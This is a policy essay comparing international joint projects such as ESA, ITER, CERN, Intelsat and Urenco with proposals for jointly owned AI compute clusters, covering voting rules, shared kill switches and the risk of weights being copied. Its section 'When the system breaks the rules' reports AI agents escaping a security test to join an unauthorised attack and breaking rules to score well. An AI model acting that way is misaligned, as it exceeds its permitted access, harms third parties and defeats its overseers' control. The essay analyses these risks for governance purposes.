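Under a bolder idea, called "fair contribution", companies choose their partners freely, ESA selects a bid, and governments then adjust their payments to match where the work will be done. Suppose Germany and Spain each plan to pay €50 million towards a rocket, but the winning team will do €70 million of the work in Germany and €30 million in Spain. Germany would pay €70 million and Spain €30 million, so both would have a coefficient of 1. But Germany had not planned to spend the extra €20 million, and if it refused, the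 project would be short of money. Some industry officials doubted in 2024 that governments would accept the plan (de Selding, *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*).

ESA chose its European Launcher Challenge, which supports new rocket companies, as the trial. ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026) lists the first three awards:

| Company | Contract | Main funder | Other funders |
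|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace, Germany | €197.8 million | Germany | Austria, Norway |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg, Germany | €186.9 million | Germany | Britain |
| PLD Space, Spain | €158.9 million | Spain | Germany |

Each company still gets most of its money from its own government. The new method may help these companies choose better subcontractors, but it has not yet led governments to pay mainly for another country's rocket.

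France pressed for a wider revision at the ministers' meeting in November 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025*. In March 2026 Des Dorides and colleagues were still calling for a gradual move away from juste retour. ESA (2026) lists no decision on it among the results of the October Council meeting. Ministers are due to meet again in Rome on 15 December.

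### Components instead of cash

ITER's members cover roughly nine-tenths of its construction cost in kind, by delivering finished components, and the rest in cash for the central organisation. Euratom bears about 45 per cent of the total, and the other six members bear about 9 per cent each.

Each member has a domestic agency that orders the parts the member contributes from manufacturers. The central organisation sets the requirements and assembles the reactor, but it is usually not the manufacturer's customer, so it can't withhold payment when a manufacturer delivers late. It also needs the member's consent to give the job to another country.

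The members agreed in advance how much credit each component would earn. A member gets that credit whatever the component costs, so it bears any overrun itself. This protects the others from its overspending but makes the reactor's true cost hard to establish.

In return, all members get access to the project's knowledge. They must license inventions made for the project to each other, free of charge, for use in publicly funded fusion research. The terms are narrower for commercial use and for knowledge that a company already had. A country that pays for an eleventh of the reactor can therefore learn from all of it, though its engineers can't learn how to make a part from a licence alone.

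Members learn by manufacturing parts, which is one reason they divide up even a single component. ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel ring that will contain the hot gas, consists of nine sectors. South Korea made four and Europe five, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The European work took more than two million working hours and involved at least fifteen companies, which drew on the Koreans' experience. It would probably have been simpler for one manufacturer to make all nine sectors, but then only one industry would have learned how to make them.

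### Repairs and delays

Dividing the vessel created joints between parts from different factories. Workers must weld the sectors into a ring 19.4 metres across, so the edges have to match closely. ITER spent three years correcting the edges and finished in 2026.

Leak tests in late 2021 led engineers to a different problem, cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the cooling pipes on the vessel's thermal shield. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* attributes them to stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left over from silver plating. ITER had to lift out a section of the reactor it had already installed. Sözcü says ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe, while 24tv.ua gives about 11.

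In June 2024 the members accepted a new schedule:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First experiments | 2025 | 2033 or 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

24 Chasa's *Поне 8 г. закъснение и "милиарди евро допълнителни разходи"* gives 2033 as the earliest date for the first experiments, while 24tv.ua gives 2034. The later milestones were delayed less because the new plan skips a brief early test and starts with a more complete machine.

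The delays and repairs were expected to add about €5 billion, which the members had not yet agreed to pay when they accepted the schedule. According to Bloomberg's *Costs Jump at World’s Biggest Nuclear-Fusion Project With Delays* (2024), the original plan was to spend about $5 billion and start testing in 2020, but the budget had already passed $22 billion.

Assembly has gone better since then. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine sections almost half a year early, and the last sector of the vessel had reached the site by early October. ITER now plans to install the final section in mid-2027 instead of December, but it has not moved the experiments to earlier dates.

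In-kind supply only partly explains ITER's record. It made mismatched edges more likely and left the central organisation with little power over manufacturers. But a buyer paying cash could also have received cracked pipes. The pandemic also disrupted deliveries, and nobody had built a fusion reactor this large before.

### Paying in cash

CERN's members pay mainly in cash, on a scale based on national income. CERN normally buys from the lowest bidder that meets its requirements. If a firm from a country that has won little work bids close to the lowest price, it may get a chance to match it. Intelsat's contracts also went mainly to the best bid.

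CERN can promise its members less in contracts than ESA does, partly because they must contribute for as long as they belong. ESA's members must also pay for its mandatory activities, but ESA has to persuade governments to join each optional programme. CERN's members also want their scientists to use a laboratory that none of them could easily afford alone.

Cash gives CERN's managers more freedom to change a design or replace a supplier, but it does not ensure that they finish on time. The Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, about three years later than first planned. Some contributions are equipment rather than cash. Institutes in many countries supply parts of the detectors, so the other partners had to replace promised Russian equipment after the break with Russia in 2024.

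### What a member can withhold

If ITER's members contributed only cash and one of the six smaller contributors left, the others could cover its share by each paying 10 per cent more. But if that member stopped making a magnet, extra money would not replace the magnet quickly. Another country would have to prepare a factory, train welders and test the result, which would delay the rest of the reactor.

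In-kind supply therefore gives even a small member leverage, whatever its vote on the ITER Council. That leverage is greatest before delivery, because afterwards the member can withhold only spare parts, repairs and advice, unless the component wears out quickly and needs replacing. A member that used its leverage would also delay a machine in which it has invested. Russia was still among the members that accepted the new schedule in June 2024, more than two years after it invaded Ukraine.

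ESA's method gives members less leverage of this kind. ESA is the customer, so it can stop paying a supplier that fails to deliver. But if the replacement supplier is in another country, ESA may have to find other work for the first country to restore the balance.

A member that pays only cash can threaten to withhold future payments, but it has little leverage over a facility that is already running. When Iran asked for uranium from Eurodif in 1991, the plant had run for twelve years without anything that only Iran could supply.

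## What joint AI clusters have been proposed?

Proposals for jointly owned AI clusters differ most on whether the United States should be a member. Some would bring its allies into an American-led project so that the United States does not control the most capable systems alone. Others would have countries without a leading AI developer build a cluster together so that they depend less on the United States and China. By late 2026 no group of governments was publicly known to have agreed to either kind of proposal, although the European Union had begun to pay for shared computing sites.

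### Plans that include the United States

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a plan called "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

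MacAskill's plan would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because chipmakers depend on their industries. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join.

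A new international organisation would own the models and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Members would stop training frontier models on their own. MacAskill's draft treaty requires approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, about fifty times Belfield's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

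MacAskill wants this near-monopoly so that the project can slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Shared control is meant to stop any one country from using AGI to dominate the rest. To stay ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and he accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The terms would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements, and members would have to replace them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

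Belfield's partnership would include Taiwan, the EU and companies, possibly the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the Dutch machine maker ASML and the main American AI developers. Training would move to shared, heavily secured facilities. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better precedent than CERN, whose research has little military use. The United States led the programme and sorted its allies into three tiers according to what they paid. A country's tier affected how much technology it received, whether its firms could bid for work and how soon it got aircraft. Under a similar arrangement, a small contributor to an AI project might wait longer for the best models.

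Belfield ranks the allied project above both a private project and a purely American one on five of seven qualities, including legitimacy and safety. Belfield ranks the American project first on security and the allied project last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and Belfield says researchers have reached no consensus.

### Plans that leave it out

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money and computing power to compete alone. Oxford University's AI governance initiative hosts the paper, whose thirty or so authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They argue that a bridge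 power must either rely on foreign models and risk losing access to them, or use less AI and fall behind.

Their partnership would pool money, staff and data at a few core sites. They assume it would license its models to members, but they leave that decision and the voting rules to the founders. They want governments to supervise the managers without slowing them down.

One of the main arguments for joint clusters is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who moved to American companies long ago. They might have a reason to return, but the count is weak evidence of how many would.

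The most detailed European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with one research hub and up to five computing campuses. They estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years, which they thought would buy enough chips to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

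The companies have since built more than the plan assumed. The plan's campuses would have had about 470 megawatts of computing equipment in total, while Epoch AI estimates 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2 alone. The plan's capital costs come to about €52 million per megawatt, so a site as large as Colossus 2 would cost around €65 billion at that rate. Newer chips do more computation per megawatt, so this figure is only a rough guide to the cost of catching up.

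*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the institution would be governed. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members alongside European states. The institution would be a joint undertaking, the same EU legal form as EuroHPC. Each member would have one representative on the board, with votes weighted partly by investment. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and changes such as admitting members could also need a supermajority of the founders. The plan leaves the exact thresholds to negotiation. The institution could suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission.

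Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two founders of a European network of AI laboratories, have campaigned for a closer copy of CERN. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* makes a similar case, arguing that CERN succeeds because it concentrates talent, money and equipment in one place, and because visiting researchers take what they learn back to their own institutions. This spread of knowledge would benefit open science, but for a project that had to keep its methods secret, it would pose much the same risk that Urenco ran with A. Q. Khan.

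### Plans for a wider coalition

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also uses the name "CERN for AI", but for a global project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that a small group of companies and countries first build data centres secure enough to withstand attacks by the most capable states. They would then work together on safety, and only after that pool their resources to build systems more capable than people. The project would be mainly civilian, although he is unsure what to do about military uses.

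Brundage wants to concentrate the technology but spread decisions about it widely. He leaves the legal form and the voting rules open, but warns that if every member had a strong vote, a country with a secret AI programme could use its vote to delay the joint project while it caught up. His suggestions include giving some decisions to randomly chosen members of the public.

The strictest plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. To prevent a catastrophe from AI that people cannot control, the member states would support a single, highly secure institution and ban all other development of advanced AI. They would share the benefits, and companies could still make narrower systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not try to show that governments would accept such a ban.

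| Plan | Owner | Site | Votes | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | A new international organisation | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | By equity, plus the founders' consent on major matters | Six of nine founders must agree to unlock them |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies | Shared, secured facilities | On the F-35 pattern, rights depend on a partner's tier | On the same pattern, higher tiers come first |
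| Bridge powers | For the founders to decide | A few core sites | For the founders to decide | Probably by licence |
| European CERN for AI | An EU joint undertaking | One research hub, up to five campuses | Partly by investment | Depends on how dangerous the model is |
| Global CERN for AI | Undecided | One or several secure sites | Undecided | Remote use of the best models, wider release of weaker ones |

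The European plan has three stages for access, and members' rights would shrink as the models improved. The institution would publish the weights of its early models. Once publication became too risky, it would license weights to approved companies instead. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself and let customers use them only over a network.

### Who could outvote the United States?

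MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. He would reserve 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission. The remaining 23 per cent would be available to later buyers.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could always make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

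Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent but cannot vote, so each share they buy reduces the total number of votes. If they bought all 23 per cent, 77 votes would remain. The United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. It would also pass the test alone at the start, before anyone had bought in, if unsold shares carried no votes.

The votes attached to the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing may not count either, because a country gets a board seat only if it has more than 1 per cent of the investment. Half of the reserved equity is divided equally among countries and half by population, so even India would receive only about 1 per cent, and it would not have invested anything. The table therefore shows each case with and without those votes.

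| Who holds the later buyers' 23 per cent? | Do the reserved 10 per cent vote? | Total votes | American share | Votes the United States still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Half companies, half countries | Yes | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Half companies, half countries | No | 78.5 | 66.2% | 0.3 |
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
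| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |

The United States loses its two-thirds majority once countries buy more than 1 of the 23 percentage points if the reserved shares carry votes, or more than 11 if they do not. The plan does not list the timing of share sales among the major decisions, so the United States could perhaps use its ordinary majority to sell to companies first.

Even when all shareholders vote, the United States can get the 14.7 more votes it needs in several ways. The other eight founders have 15 votes, just enough if they all agree. The countries that bought shares later have 23, so the United States could get enough votes from them without the support of any other founder.

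The need for the founders' consent prevents this. Six of the nine must agree, so the United States needs five of the other eight, and any four founders can block consent. New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Japan's, however the equity is divided.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves this condition out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. That looks like an oversight, since the draft is supposed to spell out the plan. If negotiators copied the text, the United States, with 67.5 per cent of the votes, could choose the developer, release the weights and rewrite the treaty on its own.

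A second safeguard would require two-thirds of all equity instead of two-thirds of the votes. Shares owned by companies would then no longer help the United States, which would need another 14.7 votes in every case. Intelsat's members went further in 1973 and capped the largest member's votes at 40 per cent. MacAskill thinks the United States would not join without a majority, because it could instead develop AGI under its own control.

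### Shared shutdown and divided weights

Votes would not help if the United States took over the data centres after they produced AGI. MacAskill adds two technical safeguards against this, but the draft treaty contains neither.

The first is a set of kill switches accessible to the leaders of all the founding countries. The switches would not stop American troops or officials from entering a building, but they could disable the machines inside. If a single founder could use them, it could halt the project over an unrelated quarrel, but requiring several founders to act together would give the host more time to disconnect the switches before they agree.

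Belfield describes two ways to build similar controls into the chips. In one, the chips start a large training run only after every partner has approved it with a digital signature. In the other, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new certificate from another party. If the host seized these chips, its partners could stop the work by not issuing new certificates. Belfield expects these features to take time to develop.

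MacAskill's second safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. Cryptographers already know how to divide a secret key among nine holders so that any six can rebuild it and any five learn nothing from their parts. A government that seized a stored copy of the weights could not then use it. MacAskill proposes this only if it is technically feasible, and weights are harder to protect while a model is running.

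The United States would have to accept devices on its territory that foreign governments could use to stop its most valuable computers. The American engineers who studied shared plutonium plants in the 1970s expected host states to be wary of such devices. The United States might agree more readily if it could stop the computers in other founding countries' data centres in the same way.

### What chip suppliers could demand

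MacAskill suggests that the other democracies first form a coalition and then bargain with the United States. They have some leverage because no country makes advanced AI chips alone. ASML, which depends on German optics, is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Japan supplies materials and equipment, and South Korea makes much of the memory.

These countries could threaten to withhold their products from the United States or to sell them to China. MacAskill lists other threats, such as keeping their citizens from working on American projects, closing their markets to American AI and starting their own project. They could also promise the United States first claim on scarce chips in exchange for a share of control.

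Refusing to sell new machines would take effect slowly, because chip factories could keep using the ones they have. Refusing to service existing machines would probably take effect sooner. But the United States could retaliate, because ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego and American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede that their proposed partnership would depend on American chips unless members also invested in making them. The suppliers are therefore in a similar position to the space station's two main partners, neither of which could harm the other without harming itself.

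Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, also has much of the leverage. Taiwan would not be a founder in MacAskill's plan, so the founders' consent would not include Taiwan's.

MacAskill argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and give up little. This is less convincing for foreign kill switches and a founders' veto, which would bind the United States. These are large concessions, and a weak threat may not be enough to win them. He expects governments to take greater risks if they believe that AI will soon improve itself very quickly. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case sharing the cost would be a more important reason for them to join.

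The same control over chips could also give members leverage over countries outside the group. Belfield proposes an agreement under which suppliers would register and track advanced chips and refuse them to any country that did not accept inspection of its AI industry. MacAskill's draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership. A supplier such as the Netherlands would have to settle its own terms before promising its machines to the group, because afterward it could no longer lawfully use them to bargain for itself.

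### Shares in companies instead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rival approach, which he calls open global investment. Private companies would keep developing AGI, but people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and a cap could limit any one foreign country's stake to, say, 20 per cent. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. The companies would keep the model weights and could place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

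Bostrom mainly argues that courts and investors already understand property rights, whereas a new international organisation would be untested and might take too long to set up. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would also lose money if the host broke its promises. He admits that shareholding favours the rich, but points out that a project owned by the United States alone would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population.

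The weakness of this plan is that foreign shareholders are more certain to get money than access. Bostrom accepts that the host could still forbid a product or restrict its export. A foreign government might then collect dividends from a model that its own citizens were not allowed to use. Iran was in a similar position at Eurodif, and eventually lost the dividends too. Bostrom acknowledges that rival states would therefore still have a reason to build their own systems, but he thinks a share in the profits might make them less eager to race.

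### What governments have done

Governments have gone furthest in sharing computers, mainly through EuroHPC, which Britain joined in 2024. Abecassis and colleagues report that EuroHPC's JUPITER machine in Germany has 24,000 AI chips. They expected five AI gigafactories to be ready by 2027, which looks optimistic because the EU authorised the sites only in January 2026.

The gigafactories are the most similar existing project to the clusters in these plans, but the public owners' share of computing time does not give them a right to the weights of models that other users train there. Five sites under different operators would also form a single cluster only if their owners agreed to use them together.

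The European Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 to bring Europe's leading developers together and help them build frontier models, with access to EuroHPC's machines. The initiative gives developers public support but does not make the member states joint owners of a developer.

Some European states have set up ALT-EDIC, a joint body for language models. Juijn and colleagues counted sixteen members and a total budget of less than €100 million, which they considered far too little to build a competitive general-purpose model. ALT-EDIC aims to serve Europe's languages, so it may succeed without building a frontier model.

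For research, the Commission has created the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) and began a pilot in November 2025. The Centre for Future Generations called it promising and thought it could, with the right design, become the research hub of a CERN for AI. The Science|Business article said the Commission's efforts fell far short of what Europe needs.

There is no public sign that the United States has offered its allies votes in a joint frontier project, or that the bridge powers have founded one without the United States. Governments have so far agreed to share the cost of computers, but not to stop training models separately, which both MacAskill's plan and MAGIC would require.

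## Where do the precedents fail for AI?

The precedents are weakest as a guide to unilateral use, because a state can get its own copy of an AI model by copying some files but has to produce the uranium for a bomb. They are more useful on funding and voting, and in a few ways AI clusters suit joint ownership better than enrichment plants do.

### Copying a model

Suppose a host state seizes an enrichment plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year. That is an ordinary size, since plants range from a few hundred thousand to several million, according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts the work needed to make a kilogram of weapons-grade HEU from natural uranium at 202 SWU, and the amount needed for an efficient bomb at about 25 kilograms:

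25 kg × 202 SWU = 5,050 SWU

5,050 SWU ÷ 1,000,000 SWU a year × 365 days = 1.8 days

If the host also seized about half a tonne of reactor uranium enriched to 5 per cent, it would need only 58 SWU per kilogram and could finish in 13 hours. Other assumptions give similar results. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimates that a weapon takes about 3,900 SWU, which this plant could supply in 1.4 days.

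These are minimum times for enrichment alone. The host would first have to reconnect the centrifuges to reach weapons grade, which would probably take weeks. NTI's *Nuclear 101* includes such changes in its definition of breakout time and expresses doubt that a state would base its policy on these calculations. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for Iran to turn finished HEU into a weapon.

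Now suppose a member copies a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second:

1 trillion × 2 bytes × 8 bits = 16 trillion bits

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits a second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A stolen copy of a model is ready to run, and the original is still in place, so a stock check would find nothing missing. Partners might recover or destroy stolen uranium, but they could never be sure they had found every copy of a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the limits of the nuclear comparison.

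Model weights can be copied, so they are more like the centrifuge drawings that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands than like uranium. But Pakistan needed years to build machines from the drawings, whereas a government with a copied model needs only chips to run it. A model with a trillion two-byte weights would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 25 would cost roughly $800,000. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, but a spy agency looking for software flaws might need only a few copies of the model.

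The owners can make copying a model slow and hard to hide. If they limited the site's outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second, copying two trillion bytes would take 18 and a half days. They would also have to search people at the door, because that much data fits on a pocket-sized drive. In an online discussion of Forethought's Intelsat report, a commenter who appears to be one of its authors suggests requiring strong security from contractors and member governments. If the founders also divided the encrypted weights among themselves, as MacAskill proposes, members could use the models over a network without holding them, much as France runs centrifuges it isn't allowed to open.

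If the operator of an AI cluster switched off network access after a quarrel, a member without the weights would lose the model the same day, whereas a French operator could keep its centrifuges running for years after a quarrel with the supplier. Protecting a model against copying therefore reduces security of supply more than protecting enrichment technology did.

### Counting chips and checking their use

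IAEA inspectors can take a sample from an enrichment plant and measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium. A chip keeps no comparable record of what it has computed, and a cluster's hardware looks the same whatever it computes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". Testing the finished model only partly solves the problem, because evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026).

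But inspectors can count the chips. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of superintelligence, argue that checks are practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Their draft agreement would ban groups of more than about 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant chips that could report how they were being used.

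Even the limit of 16 would not reliably catch a stolen model. The trillion-weight model needs 25 H100s at full size, but developers can often compress a model to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality, and the trillion-weight model would then fit on seven.

Governments have not kept track of chips well so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

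A consortium could monitor its own cluster much more easily than the other machines its members run at home. Its members would know how many chips they had bought for the cluster, and their staff could read its logs and approve large jobs. The difficulty of monitoring the other machines matters most for plans in which members promise to stop training frontier models separately.

A limit on computing also becomes less effective over time. Physics dictates that weapons designers will always want highly enriched uranium, but better algorithms let AI developers get more from the same chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

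### Slow treaties and fast machines

Enrichment plants take years to build and last for decades. POWER, an American trade magazine, reports that Urenco will start building its next plant in New Mexico in 2029 and install the last centrifuges in 2036. But companies usually write off AI chips over about five or six years, and move their largest training runs to newer chips sooner than that.

A state that bought a tenth of a cluster would have to keep paying to stay near the frontier. Each new generation of chips would need a budget and probably a vote, so the other members would have repeated chances to force it out. Belgium could own part of one Eurodif plant for 33 years without having to choose between paying again and falling behind.

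Negotiations are also slow compared with AI development. Intelsat's founders took two years to agree on their interim terms. If computing capacity at the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold in that time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which supports an IAEA-like body for AI, lists the pace of diplomacy and the risk of industry capturing the institution among the main reservations. Abecassis and colleagues say that CERN, Intelsat and similar projects would need significant changes to move fast enough.

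Forethought considers two years quick for such a negotiation, and credits the small number of negotiators, American impatience and the decision to leave hard questions for a later agreement. Governments negotiating over AI could copy the small group and the delay of hard questions, but not the impatience. A treaty could also set only the rules for how members vote and pay, and let a board choose the chips. However, Forethought expects that allies with more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964 might hold out for better terms, so AI talks could take longer.

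The chips' fast ageing has one advantage for the partners, because a host that seized a cluster would soon need new chips from abroad. The partners could not rely on this if the host could gain a decisive lead by using the cluster for a few months.

### Private owners in one country

Governments paid for most of the facilities in the precedents, but companies built the first large AI sites. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most leading developers rent from companies like these. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI as the only major specialist developer that owned most of the computing power it used, and SpaceX has since bought xAI.

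AI computing capacity is also concentrated in one country. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent everywhere else. The Chinese figure in particular is uncertain, since Abecassis and colleagues used an estimate of 15 per cent in 2025. Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

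Private ownership is the easier of these problems to solve. German utilities own a third of Urenco, and COMSAT, a private company, held the American share of Intelsat. Forethought gives several reasons why governments may become more involved in AI, including its cost, energy demand and military importance. States could pay companies to build or run a joint site. But the US government founded COMSAT before any commercial satellite system existed, whereas AI firms already have the machines and the customers.

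The concentration in the United States is harder to overcome. The United States was also the dominant member of Intelsat, but it chose to share before it had a working system to give up. A state shut out of a joint cluster in the United States would also have more trouble replacing what it lost than Spain or Belgium would have had if France had cut them off.

### Military use

CERN, Intelsat and the Treaty of Almelo separated civil from military use by activity, equipment and material respectively. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. Intelsat carried mainly civilian traffic, and armed forces set up their own satellites for secret messages. The Treaty of Almelo bans using uranium for explosives, and inspectors can at least look for the uranium.

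A general-purpose AI model is much harder to divide in this way. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can repair them can also find flaws in an enemy's software. The owners could agree not to serve defence ministries, but a member with the weights could break the rule at home without its partners seeing.

Forethought expects the United States to be less willing to share a technology with such uses. Even if the governments agreed to share it, export laws could make that difficult. American arms export controls made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes.

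Forethought proposes limiting membership, perhaps to the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, or giving later members less access than the founders. It also suggests that AI might one day monitor how members use a model. A small alliance could work, but it would accept military use instead of preventing it, and its data centres would be more obvious targets. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Emirates in March 2026 even though the sites' founding terms gave them no military role.

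Enrichment was not perfectly separated either, as Britain's request for submarine fuel shows. But Britain had to ask openly and may need a new plant, so its partners at least had time to object.

### When the system breaks the rules

Unlike a centrifuge, which does only what its operators set it to do, an AI system may act against its operators' intentions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to METR, this happened during a security test meant to keep the agents isolated. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to score well.

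Treaties, votes and immunities restrain governments and their staff, but not a model that escapes its test environment. Some precedents could make matters worse. Under a unanimity rule like Urenco's, one member that wanted to keep a model running could block an order to stop it. A joint AI project would need to make stopping easier than starting, and would have to accept that a member might sometimes stop the work for selfish reasons.

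Joint ownership could still help indirectly. Staff from several countries would be more likely to report a problem that one company or government wanted to hide, and a project with fewer rivals could pause more easily. Some precautions, such as a narrow outgoing connection, would hinder both theft by a member and misbehavior by a model. But states can share what they learn about safety without sharing a cluster. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other joint efforts fail.

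### Where AI suits joint ownership better

Forethought's report on Intelsat lists four differences between satellites and AGI. It argues that two of them, AGI's larger benefits and the United States' greater dependence on its allies, make a joint project easier or more attractive, while greater military importance and less government involvement make it harder. Forethought concludes that none of the four rules out Intelsat as a model. That conclusion would be harder to reach if the list included the risk of the technology being copied, but the report mentions the spread of technology only as a question for later work.

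Large AI clusters are also harder to hide than enrichment plants. By Holdren's figures, modern centrifuges use 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so a plant producing one million SWU a year draws 11 to 17 megawatts on average. The computing hardware at Colossus 2 alone draws about a hundred times as much. A secret enrichment plant just large enough for one bomb a year would need under 90 kilowatts, and Iran Watch compares the size of a site with about 1,000 centrifuges to two and a half basketball courts.

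The Acheson-Lilienthal report hoped that a forbidden plant would be easy to recognise. That hope is more realistic for frontier training than it ever was for enrichment, because a government would struggle to hide another data centre the size of Colossus 2 from satellites. It is less realistic for running a stolen model, and would also be less realistic for training if developers learn to spread it over many small sites.

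Few companies can make advanced chips, so a member that broke away would have trouble equipping a rival site, whereas Britain, Germany and the Netherlands could all make centrifuges before they founded Urenco. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. This scarcity also makes it easier to punish a member that has done nothing wrong.

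Forethought put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion in 2025. An ally might therefore accept a 2 per cent share of an AI project on terms it would have refused for satellites. But the larger market also gives the leading member more to gain by breaking the agreement and keeping everything.

A stronger argument is that members would not have to divide the finished model. Ten states that pay equally for an enrichment plant each get a tenth of the uranium, but if they pay equally for a training run, each can use the whole model. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training does not rise with the number of users, although the cost of running the model does. They project that the most expensive training run in 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion, but warn that the method is unreliable. Ten partners would pay $660 million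 each, and refusing one of them a copy would not give the other nine any more of the model.

### The debate over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Supporters of the comparison stress that both technologies have civil and military uses, matter greatly to national power and could cause global harm. Much of this research deals with arms races, safety rules and inspection agencies, so less of it concerns joint ownership of plants.

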